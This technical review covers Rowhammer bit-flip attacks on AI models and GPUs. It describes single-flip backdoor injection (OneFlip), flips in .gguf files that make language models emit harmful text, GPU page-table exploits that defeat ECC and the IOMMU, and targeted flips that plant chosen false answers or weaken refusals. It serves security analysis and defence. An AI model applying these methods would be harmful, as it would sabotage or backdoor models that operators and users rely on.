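In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of bit flips to one. Their method, OneFlip, changes one weight by a modest amount, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. The attacker then computes a faint image pattern that makes the input to this weight unusually large. If the input is 10, the product rises from 7.5 to 15, which can be enough to push the classifier towards the attacker's chosen class. Ordinary images produce a small input to this weight, so the change barely affects how they are classified.

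The flip and the trigger had almost no effect separately. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the model assigned 14% of images to the chosen class with the trigger alone and 10%, the rate expected by chance, with the flip alone. With both, it assigned 99.96% of images to that class. Across four image datasets, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and reduced normal accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. According to Li and colleagues, earlier backdoor methods needed from about ten to a few hundred flips.

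Li and colleagues obtained these success rates by changing bits in software, and the package they released reproduces the rates without any hammering. For the hardware step, they used Blacksmith's code on two desktop machines, one with DDR3 and one with DDR4, and found 22,918 cells that could flip. The same cells remained vulnerable after a restart. The researchers don't report separately how often the hardware attack succeeded.

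*ROBBIN* (2026) criticises OneFlip and similar methods for ignoring that hammering a row can flip vulnerable cells other than the intended one. An extra flip in an exponent can ruin the model, so the tiny loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues measured applies only if only the intended bit changes.

Defenders could retrain the model so that the attacker no longer knows its exact weights. When Li and colleagues did this and adapted their attack, the average success rate fell to about 13% on CIFAR-10 and below 6% on the other three datasets. The best attempts still exceeded 98%, so retraining makes the attack unreliable but doesn't rule it out. Checking the weights periodically leaves time for an attacker to flip a bit between checks, while constant checking uses processor time and memory bandwidth.

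The study did not test any language models. All the models it tested used 32-bit weights, while most language models use weights of 16 bits or fewer. Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low, because the attacker needs a copy of the model and a program running on the same machine.

### The claim about .gguf files

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, searched .gguf versions of language models including Qwen and DeepSeek for sensitive bits and selected 15. When flipped, five were meant to cause factual errors, five to weaken reasoning and five to produce harmful text. They chose another 15 bits at random for comparison.

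Flipping the selected bits did much more damage. When the flips were meant to produce harmful text, the researchers classed 91.2% of samples as harmful. One model answered an ordinary question by calling for the extermination of humanity. Three software agents assessed the damaged models' outputs and debated their disagreements, so the percentages depend partly on how well they judged.

The same flips reduced average accuracy to 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips. A model that gets nearly everything wrong is dangerous if somebody acts on its answers, but its errors are easy to notice, so the result looks more like sabotage than a hidden takeover of the model's behaviour.

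Bit flips in the file's header and metadata reduced accuracy to zero and produced no harmful text, which suggests that the program could no longer read the file. A program normally reads those parts only when it loads the model, so flipping them after loading would probably have no effect until the program next loads the model.

These comparisons appear to rely on bits changed in software. Yan and colleagues also claim to have carried out the complete attack on hardware, flipping one chosen bit with 100% success in as little as 31.7 seconds and reducing accuracy from 73.5% to zero. They call the attack remote, but the attacker gains access to the victim's computer over a network and then runs a program there. An attacker with permission to change the model file could simply edit it.

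Yan and colleagues report a puzzling "attack frequency" of 464.3 times per second. If each of these were one opening of a memory row, there would be only about 30 openings in a 64-millisecond refresh interval, compared with the 45,000 or more that Frigo and colleagues needed. The figure may refer to long bursts of accesses instead, but if it doesn't, something other than Rowhammer must have changed the bit. Until another group reproduces the hardware step, the study is better evidence that some bits in .gguf files are sensitive than that an attacker can flip them in practice.

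### When the weights continue to a GPU

If the whole model fits in GPU memory, the weights need host memory only while the model loads. A bit flip has to occur after the computer reads the weight from disk and before the GPU copies it, which may leave only seconds or minutes.

The page cache can keep weights exposed in host memory for longer. A bit flip there doesn't affect the model already running on the GPU, but the GPU can receive the wrong weight if the model restarts or the operator starts a second copy. When a model is too large for the GPU, some programs also keep part of it in host memory, where it remains exposed for as long as the model runs.

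ECC on the GPU can't detect that a weight was corrupted before it reached the GPU. Suppose a bit flip in host memory changes a weight from 0.5 to 0.75. The PCIe link adds a check code to the data, but it calculates the code from 0.75, so the code only confirms that 0.75 crossed the link unchanged. The GPU then calculates its own ECC check bits from 0.75 too, so the stored weight passes every later check. If a stray particle then flipped one bit of the stored weight, ECC would restore it to 0.75, not 0.5.

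ECC in host memory protects the weight better because the computer calculated the check bits while the weight was still 0.5. It can correct a single flip when the GPU fetches the data, although *ECC.fail* shows that an attacker can sometimes bypass it. Many desktops and laptops don't have ECC memory.

The argument about GPU ECC follows from how the check bits are made. Li and colleagues did not test it, because the models they attacked ran from host memory. To catch a bit flipped in host memory, the operator has to compare a checksum of the weights on the GPU with one from a trusted copy of the file. Checking the file only before loading can miss a flip that happens afterwards.

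## Can weights be altered in a GPU's own memory?

Attackers can alter weights in the memory of some workstation cards that use GDDR6. In 2025, researchers flipped eight bits on one such card with its error correction switched off. A year later, researchers could flip tens of thousands of bits on each of four similar cards, and switching on error correction no longer stopped the attack. These results do not extend to the HBM in the large data-centre GPUs that run the biggest models, although researchers have flipped bits in HBM chips on laboratory test boards.

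### The first flips on a graphics card

Rowhammer research concentrated on CPU memory for a decade. *GPUHammer* describes three obstacles that made graphics memory look harder to attack:

- **Unknown layout.** Nvidia does not publish which addresses lie in which row, and even an administrator can't look up the physical location behind a GPU address.
- **Slow reads.** A read from GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, roughly four times as long as on a CPU. The memory also refreshes its rows often, about every 22 milliseconds on the card tested, so a simple program can't open a row enough times between refreshes.
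- **Undocumented defences.** GDDR6 chips have their own form of TRR, and researchers had no open test equipment for studying it.

GPUs make up for slow reads by handling many requests in parallel, and the researchers used this to open rows about five times as fast as a simple program could. They tested four of the several hundred memory banks on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, and found eight bit flips, with at least one in each of the four.

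Eight bit flips were enough to ruin a model. In tests on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, a flip in the top exponent bit of one weight reduced accuracy by between 56 and 80 percentage points. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, according to Tom's Hardware.

The attack worked only if the attacker's program shared the GPU with the victim's, ECC was off, and a sensitive weight was stored in one of the few cells that could flip. With so few cells to choose from, an attacker could wreck a model but was unlikely to be able to steer it towards particular answers. The five classifiers were also older designs and much smaller than today's language models.

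### Why a page table is a worse target than a weight

The GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them as well as in the weights. Suppose an entry in the page table of the attacker's program maps an address to physical page 1,000. If the bit worth 16 flips from 0 to 1, the entry points to page 1,016 instead. The entry still looks valid, so the GPU accepts it, and the program can now read and write a page that was never assigned to it.

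If page 1,016 holds part of someone's model, the attacker can change that part. The damage is much greater if the page holds page-table entries, because the attacker can then use ordinary writes to point those entries at any page in GPU memory. A single bit flip therefore gives the attacker access to all of the GPU's memory.

This makes the attack more useful than flipping a bit in a weight. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, since the page table works the same way whatever the GPU is running. Once the program can write anywhere, it can set any number of weights to exact values, not just alter those that happen to lie in weak cells. ECC doesn't detect these changes, because the GPU calculates new check bits for every ordinary write. The attack also works on a workstation with no other users, because the corrupted page table belongs to the attacker's own program.

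In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) carried out such an attack on an RTX A6000 with ECC off. They read another program's secret keys and a language model's weights. For a closed model, theft of the weights could matter more than sabotage.

The researchers also changed a model's behaviour without touching its weights. PyTorch, a common framework for running models, multiplies matrices using Nvidia's cuBLAS library, whose machine code is stored in the GPU's memory. They altered a single branch in that code, a point where the program chooses which instructions to run next. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero, whichever model was using the library. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would not have revealed the change.

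### From the GPU to the whole computer

A GPU can access host memory through DMA, so an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can try to attack the host too. Three groups of researchers showed this in 2026. According to *GPU Memory Exploits*, a website about the attacks GDDRHammer and GeForge, both corrupt the GPU's page tables, though at different levels, to take over address translation and gain access to GPU and host memory.

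GDDRHammer and GeForge both worked with the IOMMU switched off. This limits the attacks, but Lin and colleagues' GPUThor, which compares all the GPU attacks, describes a disabled IOMMU as a common default on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

GPUBreach gained administrator control with the IOMMU on. The GPU and its driver exchange data through a region of host memory, and the IOMMU has to let the GPU write there. The driver runs with the operating system's privileges and trusts some of the data in that region. GPUBreach corrupted this data, which caused the driver to write to the wrong places in the operating system's memory. The IOMMU didn't block the attack because the GPU wrote only to the region it was allowed to use.

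A driver that checked the data before using it would close this route, but it would not protect the GPU's own memory, where the attacker already has full access. The researchers reported the attack to Nvidia in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

### From dozens of flips to hundreds of thousands

The early GPU attacks relied on very few flips. Lin and colleagues compiled these figures for the RTX A6000, taking those for the earlier attacks from the original papers:

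| Attack | Flips per GB | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image classifiers |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host with ECC on |

The number of bit flips also varies from card to card. When Lin and colleagues ran the GPUHammer method on several cards, they found 19 flips on an RTX A4500 and 658 on an RTX A5000. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports a similar spread for GeForge, with 202 flips on an RTX A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060. The RTX 3060 is a consumer card, so the problem extends beyond workstations.

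GPUThor achieves a much higher count because it opens the right rows more often. Earlier attacks used most of their accesses to divert the memory's built-in defence, which left few for disturbing the target. A GPU feature meant to save time also hindered attempts to concentrate on the target. It combines repeated requests for the same row, so the row opens once rather than several times.

Lin and colleagues found conditions in which the GPU does not combine the requests, and worked out how often the memory's defence acts. This let them open a row up to 110,000 times per refresh period, 6.6 times as often as with GPUHammer. The most sensitive cells on their cards flipped after only 12,300 to 15,800 openings.

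They tested four cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation, hammering four banks on each for 24 hours per bank with ECC off:

| Card | Flips found in four banks | Flips per GB | Share of cells that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 1 in 118,000 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 1 in 114,000 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 1 in 23,000 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 1 in 75,000 |

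The A5000's memory comes close to the 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte that Blacksmith produced on the most vulnerable DDR4 memory, so the memory on these cards no longer looks safer than CPU memory.

More flips also make the page-table attack faster. A flip is useful only if it hits the part of an entry that holds the address. Finding such a flip on the A6000 took more than 20 hours with the older method and less than a minute with GPUThor. The whole attack, from the search to control of the machine, took between 0.6 and 1.2 minutes on the four cards with ECC off.

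### Why error correction is not enough

To get past SECDED, an attacker needs at least two flips in the same block, which on these GPUs seems to be 16 bytes long. If *n* flips fall at random among *B* blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

n² / 2B

Four banks of the A5000 contain 16.8 million blocks. If 94,389 flips were spread among them at random, about 266 blocks would have two flips, and Lin and colleagues counted 306. For the A6000, the expected number is 49, and they counted 53. The flips therefore occur almost as if they were independent, so an attack that causes twice as many flips produces about four times as many blocks with two flips.

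This explains why ECC worked against the earlier attacks. At GDDRHammer's rate of 758 flips per gigabyte, the formula predicts fewer than one double error on the entire 48 GB card.

With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flips and 2 with three across the four cards. These are the errors ECC would have had to handle had it been on. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the blocks with two flips and both of those with three.

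The researchers then switched ECC on and repeated the test on the A6000. They could not do this on the other three cards, which they had rented from a cloud provider that did not let them enable ECC. They caused 94 detected uncorrectable errors and one silent error in four banks of the A6000.

When two bits flip in the same block, the GPU detects the error and stops all running programs, but they can still use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after detection. If the data belong to a page table, that is long enough to misuse the resulting access. The hardware still attempts a repair, which may make the damage worse. The 94 errors left between 2 and 13 wrong bits each.

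If three bits in a block flip, the GPU treats them as a single flip in a fourth bit. It flips that bit, which was correct, adds one to its count of repaired errors and continues with four wrong bits. An administrator who checked the counter would see a repaired fault.

Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to take control of the host computer. The attack with the silent error worked even with the IOMMU on, because the program kept running and had time for the GPUBreach route through the driver. The attack with detected errors worked only with the IOMMU off, because 10 milliseconds was too short for that route. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable positions. Finding them took about four days, and the final step of the attack took less than two minutes.

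The result depends on one silent error on one card. It proves that the attack is possible, but one case is not enough to estimate how often other A6000 cards would have a usable triple flip. The A5000 had two in the test without ECC, so the A6000 was probably not an outlier.

Nvidia has not published its error-correcting code, so how it works is also uncertain. The errors that Lin and colleagues observed fit the earlier estimate of one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. But a code that corrects every single-bit flip and detects every double-bit flip in 128 data bits needs at least nine check bits, and a byte has only eight. Either the code combines its check bytes in some way, or some double-bit flips go undetected.

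ECC is still a serious obstacle to changing a weight directly. An attacker would need three flips in the block that holds the weight, and would have to accept a fourth wrong bit whose position the hardware determines. The page-table route avoids this difficulty because one lucky error gives the attacker ordinary write access to all the weights.

### Crashes as a form of attack

Some attackers may only want to stop the model. With ECC on, this is much easier than taking control of it, because any detected uncorrectable error disables one of these workstation cards until somebody resets it.

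On the A6000, Lin and colleagues caused about one such error per hour. They estimate one every 20 minutes for the A5000, based on its higher number of double flips. They cite a study of a cloud system in which GPU nodes took 0.3 hours on average to recover. At one error per hour, a node would be offline 22.7% of the time.

The estimate assumes that the attacker returns to the card after every reset. A provider that recorded which customer's program was running before each crash would probably find the attacker within a day.

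The errors can also affect the card permanently. After a detected uncorrectable error, the GPU retires the affected row and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spare rows, so after a ninth error in the same bank, the GPU reports that it can no longer replace the row, which makes the card eligible for return as defective. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. A malicious customer could take a provider's card out of service this way, and Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could do the same to get a free replacement.

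Server GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine a detected error to the program that ran into it, so other customers' programs keep running. This doesn't help against silent errors, which go undetected.

### The cards that did not flip

GPUThor failed on more GPU models than it succeeded on. Lin and colleagues got no bit flips from it on an A10, a mobile RTX 3080, an L4, an L40, several workstation cards of the newer Ada generation, an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X memory or an A30 with HBM2.

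They tested only 1 GB of memory on each of these cards, but the same amount on the least vulnerable of the four Ampere cards would have contained more than 70,000 flips. Even at GPUHammer's rate, 1 GB would have produced about 16. The cards with no flips therefore withstood this attack very well.

Lin and colleagues failed to flip bits on the L4 and the A30, but these cards may not withstand a future attack. The researchers developed their method by studying the memory defence on cards whose bits were already known to flip, and a different defence could require a different method. The first part of their technique, which prevents the GPU from combining requests, did work on the L4 and the A30. The failure therefore probably comes from the memory, either because its defence is better or because its cells are sturdier.

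The A10 is the most puzzling case because it showed no bit flips, although it belongs to the same generation as the vulnerable cards, has the same type of memory and uses the same processor design as the A5000 and A6000. The study's discussion says that GPUThor worked on every card of this kind that the researchers tested, but the appendix lists no flips for the A10 or the mobile RTX 3080. A GPU's name and generation are evidently not enough to tell whether its memory is vulnerable.

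One possible explanation is that different companies made the memory chips. The A6000 had Samsung chips, but the cloud provider's settings hid the memory manufacturer on the other cards. Card makers can buy the same type of memory from more than one supplier, so two cards of the same model might have different chips. According to *GPU Memory Exploits*, the work behind GDDRHammer and GeForge covered 25 GPUs with GDDR6. That sample is broader than GPUThor's, but the methods were weaker.

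### HBM on a laboratory test board

Most large language models run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, so their weights could be altered if bits in this memory can be flipped. Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues tested six HBM2 chips in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) and found bit flips in every row they tried. In the worst row, 247 of 8,192 bits flipped, or about 3%.

Olgun and colleagues tested the chips on boards with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits researchers can configure, rather than on GPUs. This gave them direct control over the commands sent to the memory. They switched off ECC and sent no refresh commands, which also disabled the memory's built-in Rowhammer defence. Each test ended within 32 milliseconds, before the cells would normally lose their charge, so the flips came from disturbance.

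A program on a GPU has none of these advantages. It can't turn off memory refresh, and its requests have to go through the GPU's caches and memory controllers. The 3% figure measures how sensitive the cells are, and an attacker on a real GPU should expect far fewer flips.

HBM2 cells do not seem to be more resistant to bit flips than GDDR6 cells. Bits in the most sensitive HBM2 row flipped after its two neighbouring rows had each been opened 14,531 times, which took 1.3 milliseconds. Bits on the cards in the GPUThor study flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 openings. The studies used somewhat different methods, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they give no reason to think that stacked memory such as HBM2 is naturally immune.

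Olgun and colleagues also examined RowPress, a second way to disturb a row, in which the attacker keeps the neighbouring row open for longer instead of opening it more often. When that row stayed open for the longest time the HBM2 standard allows, the number of openings needed fell by a factor of about 220 on average. A single opening was enough when the row stayed open for 16 milliseconds, but that is hundreds of times longer than the standard permits.

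The researchers also found that one HBM2 chip had an undocumented defence, a form of TRR. They worked out how it chose which rows to protect and then got round it. They conclude that a practical attack on systems with HBM is likely to be possible.

### Does this mean that data-centre GPUs are vulnerable?

The evidence on HBM is mixed. The laboratory tests show that HBM2 cells can flip and that at least one built-in defence has gaps, but GPUThor found no flips on the A30, the only GPU with HBM in the study. *GPU Memory Exploits* says neither the A100 nor the H100 is currently known to be vulnerable to GDDRHammer or GeForge.

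The website suggests that error correction inside the memory probably hides single flips on the A100 and H100. If so, cells may still be flipping, but an attacker who can't see single flips has trouble finding the weak cells needed to prepare an attack. However, researchers have already bypassed this kind of correction in DDR5, and Lin and colleagues expect HBM3 and GDDR7, which also have it, to remain vulnerable to several flips at once.

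The history of GDDR6 is a reason for caution. In early 2025, nobody had reported a bit flip on a GPU with this memory. The first attack produced 16 flips per gigabyte, and ECC seemed to solve the problem. About a year later, the best attack produced thousands of times as many, and ECC was no longer sufficient. The increase came from researchers learning more about the memory, which had not become weaker.

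HBM may also turn out to be vulnerable, but the data-centre GPUs that use it normally run with ECC on and have better ways to contain errors than workstation cards. It is reasonable to treat them as less exposed, although a small number of failed attempts does not prove that they are safe.

Workstation cards still matter, because small companies, universities and individuals run open models on them and cloud providers rent them out. A 48 GB card can hold a 70-billion-parameter language model if each weight is stored in 4 bits, since the weights then take up about 35 GB.

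### What the attacker still needs

All these attacks require running a program on the GPU, so sending prompts to a chatbot is not enough. The attacker has to rent time on a shared card or persuade a workstation's owner to run a program that uses the GPU. The attacker does not need administrator rights.

Whether customers share a GPU depends on how the provider divides it. *GPUHammer* considers time-sharing, while the GPUBreach study by Lin and colleagues leaves out virtual GPUs and Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU, which splits one card into separate parts. Providers use these two mainly on server cards with HBM.

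The successful attack on ECC also took place under favourable conditions. The A6000 was in the researchers' laboratory and had no other users, which makes memory allocation predictable. Four days of preparation would be harder on a busy shared card, where other customers' programs start and stop.

Direct evidence for language models is limited. GPUHammer damaged image classifiers. GPUBreach read a language model's weights and damaged other models through their library code. GPUThor showed that an attacker could take control of the machine and so could rewrite any model on it, but the study did not test this on a model.

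### Nvidia's advice

In its July 2025 *Security Notice*, NVIDIA responded to customers' questions about GPUHammer and described Rowhammer as an industry-wide DRAM problem. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the company urged customers to turn on system-level ECC and said the risk varies with the memory device, platform, design and settings. On newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory, that correction is always on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

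Many cards nevertheless ran without ECC. ECC can slow a GDDR6 card by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory, or 3 GB on a 48 GB card, which is a problem when a language model barely fits. In the GPUBreach study, Lin and colleagues found two cloud services that offered A4000 and A6000 cards with ECC off by default.

After GPUThor, Nvidia issued a second notice, number 5873, in August 2026. OSG (2026), an organisation that pools computers for scientific research, summarises it for its members. Nvidia still recommends ECC but no longer treats it as a complete defence. It advises operators to do the following as well:

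- switch on the IOMMU and check that it actually restricts the GPU;
- use data-centre products where security matters most;
- watch for ECC errors, unexpected resets and replaced memory rows;
- review which customers and programs share a GPU.

The notice lists the four Ampere cards as those on which researchers had demonstrated flips. According to CyberInsider, Nvidia also says that there were no flips on GDDR6X and HBM2e. Lin and colleagues list the A30's memory as HBM2, not HBM2e, so Nvidia may have named a newer type of memory than the one tested.

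According to OSG, Nvidia says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. "Limit" is more accurate, because the attacks that used detected errors failed with the IOMMU on, but the attack that used a silent error succeeded. The IOMMU also doesn't protect a model in GPU memory, because the attacker can alter its weights without reaching the host.

Monitoring can also miss errors. The GPU replaces a row only after detecting an error, so row replacements don't reveal silent errors. Lin and colleagues also found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops rising. A sudden increase is a useful warning, but a steady count doesn't prove that no errors are occurring.

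A driver update can't fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers will release their code on 15 November 2026. That will make the attack easier to repeat, so operators of the affected cards have until then to change their settings.

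## How many bits must change, and can real memory supply those flips?

One well-chosen bit can wreck a language model with 14 billion parameters, at least when researchers change the bit in software. An attacker who relies on Rowhammer can't choose so freely, because only some memory cells flip. The practical danger therefore depends on how many different bits would serve the attacker's purpose. A model with 16-bit weights probably has enough bits that would break it. Steering a model towards particular answers usually takes several specific flips, which are very unlikely to be available by chance alone.

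### Image classifiers came first

In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan tried to ruin image classifiers with integer weights. They thought floating-point networks were too easy a target, because flipping the top exponent bit of almost any weight would ruin one. Integer networks tolerated random flips well; ResNet-18, a common image classifier, was about as accurate after 100 of them as before. Chosen flips did far more harm. Early attacks on classifiers needed between three and a few tens of flips, according to *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025).

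Rakin, He and Fan changed the bits in software. A year later, Yao, Rakin and Fan used Rowhammer on real memory in *DeepHammer* (2020). They tested which cells would flip and limited the attack to bits those cells could change. This is harder than choosing among all the bits in a model, and most studies of language models have gone back to letting the attack choose any bit.

### What a few flips do to a language model

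Guo and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The intact BF16 versions scored between 53% and 77% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. After one bit was flipped, all seven scored zero. Guessing would give about 25%, so the damaged models had presumably stopped producing usable answers.

The damage carried over to other tasks. Flips chosen for MMLU also reduced two of the models' scores to zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Both models still scored above zero on easy science questions, at 32% and 41%. The altered weight always stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for abnormally large values would have missed it.

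INT8 weights held up slightly better. When Guo and colleagues attacked only the integers, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three took 3, 5 and 7 flips. But INT8 models usually contain other numbers too, and the software in these tests used floating point for some small sets of numbers that shift or rescale a layer's results. When the attack could also flip bits in those, one flip was enough every time. Each result is the best of three runs and is based on only 100 questions, so it shows what a lucky or persistent attacker might achieve rather than what usually happens.

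Storing weights in 4 bits doesn't protect a model either. In the study that assumed an attacker who knows only a model's architecture, Almalky and colleagues reduced four 4-bit models to guessing level on MMLU with 1 to 24 bit flips.

Gibberish output reveals an attack, so Xu and colleagues aimed for wrong answers in readable language. They flipped 50 bits in the INT8 versions of five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and 100 bits in versions that used FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. The accuracy of the INT8 version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K fell from 65.7% to 7.6%. When asked for the world's tallest mountain, it named Mauna Kea in Hawaii.

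Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how natural the model's GSM8K answers sounded, and the score dropped only from 66 to 63 out of 100. However, they told GPT-4o to be lenient and to ignore both factual errors and incoherence. Most users would notice something wrong when the damaged model, asked for the boiling point of water, replied that it was looking for a simple answer, perhaps 0.7 or 1.2 degrees.

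*TFL*, a 2026 paper by the same three researchers as *SBFA*, describes an attack that makes a model give a particular wrong answer. After 3 to 14 flips, three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters named the wrong person as the first president of the United States and the wrong mountain as the highest. The attack needs far fewer flips when the false answer is plausible. Making Qwen3-8B answer with William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, and Mount Chimborazo took 4 flips, and the false president alone took one. Making it answer with an unrelated Japanese name and an invented mountain took 32.

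The paper describes the attack's effect on other questions as minor, which seems optimistic. After the attack, the INT8 models scored 36% to 52% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. Xu and colleagues measured the same three models at 71% to 75% when intact. The two studies may have run the test differently, but a gap this large suggests that the models lost a lot of factual knowledge. The evidence also covers only two target questions.

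Some attacks make a model expensive to use rather than wrong. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that certain experts are especially active when a model ends its answer. They flipped bits in the router to steer the model away from these experts, so it often kept writing until it reached the token limit (1,024 in the main tests). A customer who pays by the token would pay for the extra text.

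The attack flipped three bits per expert and targeted between 2 and 40 experts, for a total of roughly 6 to 120 flips. The smaller attacks were unreliable. Targeting two experts in Mixtral made answers to a news-sorting task three times as long, but summaries of conversations barely changed. Targeting 37 experts made the news answers 26 times as long. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's answers grew several hundredfold, partly because its normal answers were only a token or two long and partly because the larger attack made the model produce gibberish. The paper's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from switching experts off directly, without any bit flips.

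Earlier work has also found that bit flips can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

| Study | Models and number format | Bits flipped | Effect | Where the flips took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Seven models, BF16 and INT8 | 1, or up to 7 in integers alone | Accuracy below guessing level, usually zero | Software |
| Almalky and colleagues | Four models, INT4 | 1–24 | Accuracy at guessing level | Software |
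| Xu and colleagues | Five models, INT8 and FP4 | 50 or 100 | Readable but wrong answers | Software |
| *TFL* | Three models, BF16 and INT8 | 3–14 | Chosen wrong answers to two questions | Software, plus a Rowhammer set-up with no reported model results |
| Lin, Zheng and colleagues | Four mixture-of-experts models | About 6–120 | Much longer answers, often up to the token limit | Software |

### Why a few bits are enough

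The damage depends on how far a flip moves a number and how much of the computation uses that number.

Flipping exponent bits changes a number the most, and even bits below the top one can have a large effect. In BF16, a weight of 0.002 has the exponent 118, or 01110110 in binary. Flipping the bit worth 8 makes the exponent 126 and multiplies the weight by 2⁸, or 256. The new value is about 0.5, which is a large error but may still be an ordinary value for that layer.

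Some numbers affect far more of the model than a single weight does. A flip in a quantization scale changes every weight that shares it. The small sets of numbers that INT8 models keep in floating point can have a similarly broad effect, because the model uses them to shift or rescale the results of whole layers. This helps explain why Guo and colleagues always succeeded with one flip when they could attack these floating-point numbers.

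The effect of a flip also depends on the input that the weight multiplies. Almalky and colleagues point out that language models have outlier activations, a few intermediate results with extreme values. Suppose a flip changes a weight by 0.1. If the weight multiplies an input of 0.5, the result changes by 0.05. If the input is an outlier of 500, the result changes by 50, which can dominate the sum. Large weights that multiply outliers are especially sensitive.

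Routers are sensitive to bit flips because they select experts instead of blending many inputs. Qwen3-30B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them for each token. If a flip lowers an expert's score enough to drop it from eighth place to ninth, that expert contributes nothing. Some routers also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each expert's score. A flip in an expert's bias shifts its score for every token.

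During text generation, each new token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong.

### Why most random flips do nothing

Many bits have little influence on a number's value. In BF16, 7 of the 16 bits are mantissa bits, and flipping one changes a weight by at most half its size and sometimes by less than 1%. The model multiplies that weight by its input and adds the result to thousands of other products, so a small error usually has little effect on the total.

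Even an error that reaches the end of the computation may not change the answer. The model gives every possible next token a score and normally picks the one with the highest. *TFL* lists these scores for Llama-3.1-8B at the point where it names the first president. "George" scored 26.4 and "John" 17.4. A token's probability grows exponentially with its score, so a gap of 9 makes "George" e⁹, or about 8,100, times as likely as "John". A flip therefore has to change the scores a lot before the model picks another name.

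The damage depends heavily on which bits flip. Xu and colleagues found that 500 poorly chosen flips had no noticeable effect on an FP4 model, while 40 well-chosen ones badly damaged it. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a small Qwen model classified film reviews as positive or negative with 94% accuracy after 500 sign-bit flips. Their own attack reduced that model's accuracy to zero with one flip.

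Almalky and colleagues say that random corruption doesn't disrupt language models. That may be true of the integer models they tested, but it is too broad for 16-bit floating-point models, in which one bit in 16 is a top exponent bit. When Huang and colleagues flipped random bits in stored weights, average accuracy on programming problems fell by about four percentage points. A drop like that can result from many harmless flips and a few disastrous ones.

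### Would a useful bit land in a weak cell?

If *N* bits would do the damage an attacker wants and a share *p* of all cells can flip, the expected number of useful bits in flippable cells is

N × p

The lowest and highest flip rates that Lin and colleagues list for GPUs in their GPUThor paper are 16 and 377,552 per gigabyte. A gigabyte holds 8 billion bits, so about one bit in 500 million can flip at the lower rate and one in 21,000 at the higher. (Memory makers count slightly more bits in a gigabyte, which gives one in 23,000 for the higher rate and makes no difference to the argument.)

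Nobody has counted the useful bits in a language model, so any value of *N* is a guess. The table uses three:

- **62 bits.** This is the largest number of bits that Guo and colleagues found in any BF16 test that could each break the model alone. They tried only 100 candidates at a time, so the true number could be much higher.
- **10,000 bits.** This is an assumption that allows for many more useful bits than the tests found.
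- **8 billion bits.** This is every top exponent bit in a 16-bit model with 8 billion weights, and it applies only if almost any of them would break the model.

| Useful bits | Expected number in flippable cells at 16 flips per GB | At 377,552 flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.0000001 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 16 | 377,552 |

With 10,000 useful bits, an attacker would succeed about once in 50,000 attempts at the lower rate, if the data were rearranged at random before each attempt. At the higher rate, the chance that at least one useful bit sits in a flippable cell is about 37%. The increase in GPU flip rates over the past year has therefore made a previously impractical attack plausible, at least with error correction off.

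The last row of the table fits the earlier experiments on graphics cards, in which eight flips were enough to find one that ruined an image classifier. An attacker who only wants to break a 16-bit model has so many useful bits to target that even a low flip rate may be enough.

These figures rest on several assumptions, which don't all err in the same direction.

The calculation treats weak cells as evenly spread. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), a paper on defending language models, describes real Rowhammer flips as sparse and limited to certain locations. Guo and colleagues also found that sensitive bits cluster in particular layers. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of useful flips, but an attacker tends to get several or none, so the chance of getting at least one is lower than 37%.

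It also counts a cell as useful whichever way it flips, although a weak cell normally flips in only one direction. In the memory tested for *TFL*, about 2.74 million cells flipped from 0 to 1 and 2.75 million from 1 to 0. Allowing for direction therefore halves the result, from 0.47 to about 0.23.

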